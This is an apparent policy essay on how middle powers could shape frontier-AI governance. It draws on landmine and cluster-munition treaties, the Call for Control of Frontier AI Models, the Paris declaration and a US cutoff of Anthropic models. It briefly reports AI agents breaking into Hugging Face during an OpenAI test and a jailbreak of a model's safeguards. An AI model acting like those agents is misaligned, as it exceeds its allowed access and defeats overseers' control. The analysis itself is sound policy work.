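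Sanctions began in 2020, when the first Trump administration targeted the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a colleague over an investigation that covered American conduct in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. That September Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, citing limited resources, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give less priority to American forces. His decision gave the United States the result it wanted, however much the earlier pressure influenced him.

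After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Donald Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025. By the end of that year, they covered eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any American assets these officials have and forbid Americans to provide them with services. Many foreign banks also comply because they need access to dollars. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that some European banks would not serve him either. The court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European alternative.

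International Criminal Court warrants have restricted where leaders travel more than how they fight. Pressure on member states to enforce them works when those states value the court more than their relations with the visiting leader. President Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023 because South Africa, as a member, would have had a duty to arrest him. A year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him. Hungary received Prime Minister Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it was leaving the court.

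### Russia's neighbours leave

Until 2025, supporters of the weapons bans could point out that no country had left. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster-munitions convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, as The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* reported. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

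All five cited the danger from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (November 2026) described this as Europe returning to antipersonnel mines after decades of prohibition. In *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*, Bolton disagrees with the five states' reasoning, arguing that the treaty made smaller states safer and that civilians will suffer from the withdrawals.

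Finland is the clearest sign that the treaty once had an effect of its own. The Finnish army had long counted on mines to defend a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, and Finland joined the treaty only in 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines, which it is unlikely to have done without the treaty. The norm therefore changed Finland's conduct for more than a decade, even though Finland had something to lose, until it came to fear an invasion by Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

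Five departures out of 166 members do not end a norm, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined at about the same time. But the countries that left were among those that membership constrained most, whereas Tonga was never likely to use landmines. A count of members does not show this difference, and would not show it in an AI treaty either. The other members also responded mildly. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained was too weak.

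The landmine treaty lets a member leave after six months' notice, but a member at war must stay until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine, still at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not permit. The other members rejected the suspension and asked Ukraine to keep working with them, but they had no way to stop Ukraine. A similar exit clause in an AI agreement would make defection a violation, but it would not stop a frightened government from defecting.

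### What would carry over to AI

Members of the weapons bans could achieve something on their own. Dozens of states owned landmines and could destroy them, so the landmine treaty would have saved lives even if it had not influenced any outsider. A middle-power ban on frontier training, by contrast, would have to work mainly by changing what American and Chinese developers do, and influence on non-parties is the hardest effect of the earlier treaties to demonstrate.

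Those non-parties also expect far more from AI than anyone expected from landmines. The United States gave up most of its mines when other weapons could do the same job, but kept the option of using them in Korea, where its generals thought they had no substitute. If leaders believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, they will see no substitute for any of frontier AI. The search for alternatives that Bower describes could still help with lesser goals. A government that mainly wants new medicines might accept specialised systems in place of a more capable general one, but a government that aims to beat its rival will not.

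Shaming a government requires evidence that outsiders can see. Experts identified the mines near Shiraz from photographs on social media, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have that type. Outsiders cannot photograph a model that a company uses only inside its own data centres. The campaign to ban landmines also drew much of its moral force from survivors, while most people know AI as a product they find useful. A serious accident with identifiable victims could change that quickly.

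Allied pressure could carry over best to AI, because the United States wants its allies to buy American AI, host data centres and connect their armed forces to shared systems. Allies could refuse to use any model in joint operations that had not passed agreed tests, which would give Washington a practical reason to require the tests even if it opposed the treaty. But the shipments of cluster munitions to Ukraine suggest that members must be ready to refuse something specific, since statements of disapproval did not stop them. Article 21 of the cluster-munitions convention also lets members take part in military operations with non-parties that might use the banned weapons. Britain or Canada would probably want a similar exception in an AI treaty to protect its intelligence ties with the United States, and a broad exception would remove most of the pressure.

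It is less clear that financial pressure would work on AI. AI developers need outside money on a scale that no maker of cluster bombs ever did, which should give investors more influence. But Textron could drop one small product and remain the same company, and OpenAI could not do that with frontier AI. A pension fund can exclude a few arms manufacturers at almost no cost to its members, but selling its shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia would mean giving up a large part of the stock market, and other buyers would take them. Conditions on new money seem more realistic than divestment. Funds could agree, for example, to finance data centres only for developers that accept independent testing. Hanwha's manoeuvre is a reason to apply such conditions to a whole corporate group.

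Professional stigma might work better on AI than it did on weapons, because relatively few people know how to build a frontier model and employers compete for them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Staff can make one employer stop, but the work continues unless people at rival companies also refuse. A treaty could give researchers at many companies a shared definition of what work to refuse, and member states could offer legal protection and new jobs to those who lose theirs for refusing. A treaty would do less in China, where employees have little freedom to protest.

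A coalition would also have to protect its own staff. If its technical secretariat certified that an American company had crossed a limit, the secretariat's officials could face the same sanctions as the judges in The Hague. Members could prepare by keeping the secretariat's data and payroll away from American suppliers and by requiring their own banks to serve its staff. Both would be much easier to arrange before the first dispute.

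Even where these channels work, they are slow. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the Ottawa landmine treaty and Obama's near-acceptance of its ban, and the first reversal of his policy came less than six years later. A norm that develops this slowly could shape how governments use AI in the 2040s, but it would not help against a company that expects to build superintelligence in the next few years.

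Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, are a closer match for the older treaties. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that US and Russian resistance might prevent agreement at talks in Geneva. The landmine and cluster-munitions bans both began when governments lost patience with negotiations in the same forum and wrote their own text elsewhere, and governments could do the same for autonomous weapons. Many states can build or buy these weapons, so a coalition that renounced them would at least be giving up something its own members could have.

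## What middle powers have signed on AI so far

Governments have signed a joint text at every global AI summit since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups made up mostly of middle powers signed more pointed ones. None of these texts is a conditional agreement on restraint, and no middle power has promised to limit AI development once other states do the same.

| Text | Great powers that signed | Binding? | Limit on development | Condition or trigger | Who checks |
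|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both | No | None | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | United States | No | None | A plan to agree on thresholds of severe risk | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | United States | Yes, for states that ratify | None on training | Takes effect after five ratifications | Parties report to a joint conference |
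| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | China | No | None | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Both | No | None | None | Nobody |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Neither | No | None, but asks for tests before release | States would meet when models cross certain thresholds | Nobody yet |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Neither | No | None, but developers promise a means of shutting models down | None | National authorities, under whatever laws they have |

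### Four summits and a convention

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, as Out-Law News' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* reported. So did the EU and 26 other countries. The first two tasks they set themselves would not slow a developer down. They were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base national policies on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*.

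At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a smaller group of leaders attached a statement of intent on safety science to their declaration. That statement led to the international network of public testing institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, then signed a separate statement. According to the British government's notice, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds.

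Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made separate promises in Seoul. Each said it would define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. No other promise from these summits comes as close to a condition for stopping development, but each company sets its own level, measures the risk and decides whether to stop.

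The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty in the table. Canada, Japan, Britain, the EU and the United States have all signed it. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, so no great power can block it. The convention mainly covers the use of AI by public authorities and leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. It largely exempts research on systems not yet in use and does not cover national defence. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they think incompatible with human rights, but they do not have to do either.

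About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists wider access to AI and less concentrated markets among the statement's priorities. Britain complained that the statement did not address the harder questions of national security. A year later, more than 80 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

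Bletchley and New Delhi, the two texts that both great powers signed, are also among the least demanding.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The next text grew out of alarm about AI. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July, and in September Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he told a news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

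Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. The launch statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of the leaders were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The figure of 22 countries that circulated that week seems to be a count of leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries at 21 by 22 September.

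The countries that signed the Call at its launch included Singapore, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Türkiye, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea was not on the launch list, and a day later Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China had still not signed. The signatories therefore included the countries that make EUV machines and their most important parts, but not those that make the memory, the materials or the finished chips. The 20 launch countries produce roughly 15% of world GDP and have about 6% of the world's people, so they would have met neither the GDP nor the population threshold for activating the 2025 middle-power treaty.

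*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests, each addressed to someone different.

The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Testing is mandatory only if a law requires it, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. The EU already imposes such a duty, and Canada, Australia or Singapore could have committed to following its example. The request also covers only tests before deployment, so it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like one of those in the Hugging Face break-in.

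The signatories address their second request to governments and regional organisations, including themselves. They call for these bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Access matters to Kenya and South Africa, which have little prospect of testing a frontier model on their own. The promise of access also gives poorer countries a reason to join, however worried they are about superintelligence.

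Only the third request, that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", resembles a trigger. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. If governments ever created it, a dangerous advance would at least lead to a meeting, but it would not trigger limits on AI. Nobody has defined the thresholds or decided who would measure them, and a developer's home government could stay away from the meeting. For a conditional agreement, the signatories would also have to say in advance what they would do once a threshold was crossed.

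In the launch statement, Støre stressed that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The Call repeats warnings from scientists and executives that development could outrun the ability to manage it, but none of its three requests is about pace. A clause on slowing down might have put off some countries, because several signatories, including Canada and the United Arab Emirates, are investing heavily in AI.

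Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* for the public broadcaster NRK, reported a cool reaction in Norway. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, pointed out that the Call is not a treaty and contains no duties or sanctions. He described it as a promise to want to make rules. He thought politicians needed to show that they were acting but knew they had no power over American companies. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops, and that Europe should put more effort into innovation. He accepted that such appeals might do some good in the long run, but thought the race was moving too fast for that. Støre acknowledged that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

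### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the process. On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, around 50 people joined a meeting at the Élysée Palace, many by video. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration. The United States has its own voluntary track in the White House Accord of September 2026.

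The first list of signatories, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also has ten companies and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The next day, the list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) had nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. Sakana AI of Tokyo was no longer listed, which left nine companies.

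The wording also varies. In the Canadian version, the participants see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification". The difference has no legal effect, because the sentence is in the introduction and nothing in the declaration is binding. But treaty negotiators would have had to settle whether they agreed on verification before anyone signed.

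The launch signatories of the Call and the nine states in Paris together account for about a quarter of world GDP and only about 9% of world population. Adding India to a middle-power treaty would solve the problem of low population share, but India had signed neither text by the dates of these lists.

The declaration has three commitments. In the first, governments, researchers and developers agree to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially loss of control and misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing methods and stress-test results.

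The repository is useful because evaluators often test similar dangers in different ways, which makes their results hard for outsiders to compare. With a standard format, a Kenyan regulator could see how two models did on the same test without running it. But the findings that matter most for restraint, such as how much a model can help someone make a weapon, are the most likely to count as sensitive, and the signatories did not agree on who decides what is sensitive.

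The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the declaration's most demanding promise and some of its weakest. Signatories commit to ensuring strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with official oversight and independent evaluation. For a model that OpenAI or Anthropic trains in the United States, the main authority is American. If the United States sets a low standard for training, strict compliance requires little, and the declaration gives no other signatory the right to apply its own standard.

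Governments then recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Recognising the need does not create those laws, though a common liability rule would be a real achievement. At present, a Finnish hospital harmed by an American company's escaped AI agent might have to work out which country's courts to use before it could argue about fault.

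Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already chooses its own testers and limits what they see could probably meet the second commitment without changing its practices.

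Developers also commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the models they operate, including during training and internal use, where the reach of the EU's AI Act is uncertain. A halt would also need a working emergency stop. But the companies did not agree on when they would use it, and the promise covers only operations within their control. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that the company cannot stop. Developers only acknowledge the related risk that users will remove the safeguards from such models.

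The third commitment covers warnings. Signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious hacking and loss-of-control incidents, including early signs of harm. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not commit to setting one up. Their one firm promise here is to offer secure channels where employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The Netherlands or Canada can keep this promise by itself, but Dutch law cannot easily protect someone in San Francisco from losing their job.

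The table shows how an outsider could tell whether the signatories had kept the firmer promises.

| Promise | Who made it | Main qualification | Evidence that they kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | All | Only non-sensitive findings | A public repository with recent results in it |
| Comply with safety standards throughout a model's life | All | National authorities choose the standards | Depends on the country |
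| Support independent evaluation | Developers | Where appropriate, and in line with existing practice | Very hard to judge |
| Be able to shut models down, even in training | Developers | Only operations that they control | Outside testers watch a drill |
| Offer safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Concerns on reasonable grounds | Working channels, and legal protection for those who use them |

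None of these promises has a deadline, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to report on progress. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how the promises would be enforced, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

The Paris text is weaker than the Call in some places and stronger in others. In September national leaders wanted testing before release to be mandatory, but in November companies agreed only to support it where appropriate. The leaders also wanted an international institution, which the Paris text reduces to a mechanism that might be worth exploring. The weaker wording was probably needed to get the companies to sign. The Paris text does address shutdown, liability and whistleblowers, which the Call did not mention.

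### Carney's board and Britain's G20 year

Two proposals could give these texts a permanent institution. In September Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met foreign counterparts and said Canada was advocating regulation of AI safety alongside its partners, but suggested that it was not taking a leading role. On the day Canada and the others publicised the Call in New York, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

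The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 founded in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on standards, national regulators apply them, and members review one another's progress. It publishes an annual list of banks whose collapse would endanger the world economy, and regulators make those banks hold more capital. If Carney has the same design in mind, a technology board might list the AI developers whose failures could do the most harm, and national regulators would require them to do extra testing.

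The design suits countries that dislike treaties, but it depends on having the right members. American and Chinese regulators sit on the Financial Stability Board, so most of the banks on its list answer to a government that helped write the rules. A technology board of middle powers could publish a list of developers, but nearly all those developers would answer to governments outside the board. The United States also supported the financial board from the start, because the financial crisis had begun there and badly damaged its economy.

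Britain holds the G20 presidency for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during its presidency. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

In October 2026, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, from the London research institute Chatham House, urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate, since more of them were recognising the need. In December, the institute's *How the UK should push for safer AI* argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control of AI, but would need the United States and China on board.

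Any limit on frontier training plainly needs both the United States and China. The G20's advantage is that both are already members, as are India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Trump and Xi's talk of "joint guardrails" in November also gives Burnham something to build on. But the G20 works by consensus, so either great power can remove whatever it dislikes. In 2019 its members endorsed AI principles that did not require anyone to slow development.

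The group also leaves out many of the governments that have done the most so far. Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore are not members in their own right. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are members. Britain can invite guests, and it could also bring a text that the smaller group had already worked out. That would give the United States and China a specific proposal to consider, though they might still reject it.

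Britain has also made practical bilateral arrangements. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two countries' safety institutes will share more information on the risks of frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. A month later, ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which connects the UK AI Security Institute with its counterpart, AI Norway, and expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. It also covers shared computing infrastructure and the joint development of AI for defence, which Norway apparently considers compatible with the international appeal for control of AI that it had just led.

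### How much is a shallow agreement worth?

Langford's criticism resembles Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's well-known argument that most treaties ask for little. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) made that argument in reply to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued in the early 1990s that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. Chayes and Chayes held that when states fall short, the usual causes are vague wording or a lack of capacity, so help does more good than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

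Compliance rates can be a misleading measure of an agreement's effect. Suppose ten companies would each test a new model for six weeks without an agreement. If they sign one that requires six weeks, all ten will comply and nothing will change. If they instead sign one that requires 26 weeks, and half still test for only six, compliance will fall to 50% but the average test will lengthen from six weeks to 16.

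Deeper agreements also make cheating more tempting. A company that breaks the six-week rule gains little, since it wanted to run the tests anyway. One that breaks the 26-week rule gains up to 20 weeks on rivals that obey it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement. The success of shallow agreements without penalties is therefore very weak evidence that a halt to frontier training could work without them.

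The AI agreements signed so far change little. Anthropic and OpenAI already let some outsiders test their models, and EU law already requires evaluations and incident reports, so the Paris declaration adds little. Norway, Bahrain and Finland have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would probably have acted the same way without the Call. Even if every signatory keeps every promise, American and Chinese companies could still train larger models as fast as they do now.

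The French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint about Paris, saying that the declaration lacked teeth. Campaigners also disliked what the Call left out. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. He wanted every country to do four things immediately:

- make companies obtain a licence, before development as well as before release, by guaranteeing that a system is safe and controllable
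- hold companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI
- exclude companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements

On 28 September his colleague Mark Brakel responded to the Call itself, urging governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once.

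The institute's list has much more depth than either text, and its first demand would cover models that a test before release can miss. Middle powers could legislate on liability and market access on their own. But "every country" includes the United States, and a Dutch law against recursive self-improvement would apply to almost nothing. The list works better as a programme for governments that host developers than as a replacement for the Call.

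Defenders of modest texts can argue that the depth test misses several benefits, including that a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its promises, and it faced no penalty. The episode supports both sides, because the commitment created an expectation but the company could disappoint people with little consequence.

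The case for working bodies is stronger. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired, and the Seoul summit led to the network of institutes. These efforts employ people, and the network gave the signatories in Paris something to build on. A government that wants to verify a halt in 2029 will need evaluators who have already worked with foreign colleagues. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom asked whether agreements change conduct while they are in force, but a network of testers could be worth having even if the agreement that produced it changed little at first.

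Companies can also sign agreements that their governments have not signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed in Paris although the US government did not. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face had briefed the UN Security Council in September, the day after Trump's speech, and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Google, which did not sign in Paris, has since accepted the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, drafted these ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI after King Charles III invited people from the industry to Scotland. Nvidia, which sells the processors that nearly every developer uses, signed too.

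Voluntary promises bind a company mainly through its reputation. They may have some legal force, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, but it would be difficult to enforce a vague promise to foreign governments this way. A developer that finds the Paris commitments on shutdown inconvenient can also sign general principles instead and still appear responsible, which becomes easier as the number of such documents grows.

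The best precedent for starting with modest commitments is the ozone convention of 1985. Its parties agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments were already negotiating, and in 1987 they used that process to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which included limits and trade penalties. The convention saved governments time, though the evidence and American support probably mattered more.

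The 1992 climate convention began much as the ozone convention did, but its parties were still negotiating three decades later while emissions rose. The difference was largely the cost of acting. Industry found substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals fairly quickly, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Frontier AI is closer to fossil fuels, at least according to the governments that lead in it. If the Paris signatories want their declaration to resemble the ozone convention, they could start by setting a date for their next meeting.

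## What signing first costs, and what middle powers could do instead

Governments risked little by signing the Call and the Paris declaration, because neither text obliges them to do much. A state that accepted firmer duties would have to consider how the United States and China might respond, and whether its money and diplomatic effort would be better used on another strategy for coping with the AI race.

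### The cut-off of June 2026

From April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, because the models were unusually good at hacking. In early June it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment. After weeks of negotiation it also offered access to the EU. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the general public, with the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but stronger safeguards.

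Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the threat. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through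 a fair process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected organisations | General public |
| 12 June | Suspended | Suspended |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies | Suspended |
| 1 July | The same group, with foreign partners to follow | General public worldwide |

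The British government spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban, but an unnamed source said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The EU also had to take its case to the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide on access (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

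The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to several security commitments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists some of them. Anthropic would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for how serious a jailbreak is. The US government therefore gained earlier access to Anthropic's models, while its allies got back roughly what they had lost.

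No ally had provoked the order, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat the signatories of an AI treaty, though it is much better evidence of what Washington can do. The cut-off also hurt American customers, which was probably one reason it ended quickly. By 26 June officials had found a way to restore access to Mythos for selected American organisations while foreigners remained cut off. If AI companies start verifying their customers' nationality, the next cut-off could apply to foreigners alone and last much longer.

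American policy was also hard to predict. Ten days before the order, President Trump had asked companies to submit their models for testing voluntarily. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow frontier development, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

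### What the allies concluded

Most of the politicians who reacted to the Mythos shutdown wanted more AI of their own. Nolan (2026) collected responses from across Europe in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that his country had put safety ahead of building competitive AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. None of the politicians in Nolan's article called for limits on the technology.

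"It is never a good idea to have one option," Mark Carney said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He had drawn the same lesson at Davos. The European Commission warned that such measures must not discriminate, The Decoder reported. Some European researchers wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

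Britain's ability to negotiate alone had not exempted it from the order, but the New Statesman (2026) reported that even committed opponents of Brexit were privately pleased that the country could make its own deals with Washington on computing power and models.

These reactions are awkward for advocates of restraint. The cut-off made cooperation among middle powers look more urgent, but a government that has just lost the best models mostly wants to make sure it gets them back. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. If it is right, governments will keep focusing on access.

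### Punishment over technology policy

Older disputes give a better idea of what happens when a middle power adopts a technology policy that a great power dislikes.

Canada had passed a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies, most of them American, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs. Two days later Carney's government said it would repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but in October, less than four months after the concession, Trump broke them off again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

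Britain kept its digital tax. In December 2025 the US government suspended a technology partnership that the two countries had signed three months earlier, reportedly because of that tax and other trade disputes. According to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*, a further clash was increasingly likely, as Britain planned to bring all AI chatbots under its online safety law. Also in December, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's law on online platforms. Officials who enforce an AI agreement could expect similar treatment.

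American officials have also threatened to reduce security cooperation. In March 2019 the US ambassador in Berlin warned that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if it let the Chinese company Huawei help build its 5G network. Britain received similar warnings but still gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020. It reversed that decision in July, after new American export controls disrupted Huawei's supply of chips and made its equipment harder to trust. A revolt in the governing party also played a part, but the export controls seem to have influenced Britain more than the threat to intelligence sharing, which would also have hurt American security if carried out.

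China has used exports in a similar way. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. The chips are simple and cheap, but cars need hundreds of them, and carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages. China began to relax the ban in November, after Trump and Xi had settled an important part of the dispute between themselves in a wider trade truce. The Dutch then suspended their order.

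Some middle powers have held out under economic pressure. Australia banned Huawei from its 5G network in 2018. Two years later China, which by then had several grievances against Australia, put heavy duties on its barley and wine. Barley growers found other buyers, but winemakers struggled. Australia kept the ban, and China had removed both duties by the spring of 2024. A country that lost access to frontier AI would have fewer alternatives than the barley growers did, because very few sellers offer it.

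### A declaration, a law and an embargo

These cases concern taxes, telecoms and company ownership, so they are only a rough guide to AI. But they suggest that how much a state loses by signing an agreement depends mainly on who bears the agreement's burden.

| Commitment | Certain cost to the signatory | Who would want to retaliate | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of aims | Almost none | Almost nobody | The US Treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting |
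| A limit on its own AI developers | Lost business at home | Almost nobody | No clear case |
| Binding rules for foreign companies that sell there | Delayed or withdrawn products | The companies and their government | Canada's digital tax |
| Sanctions on non-parties | Lost services, imports and sales | Both great powers | Nexperia, on a much smaller scale |

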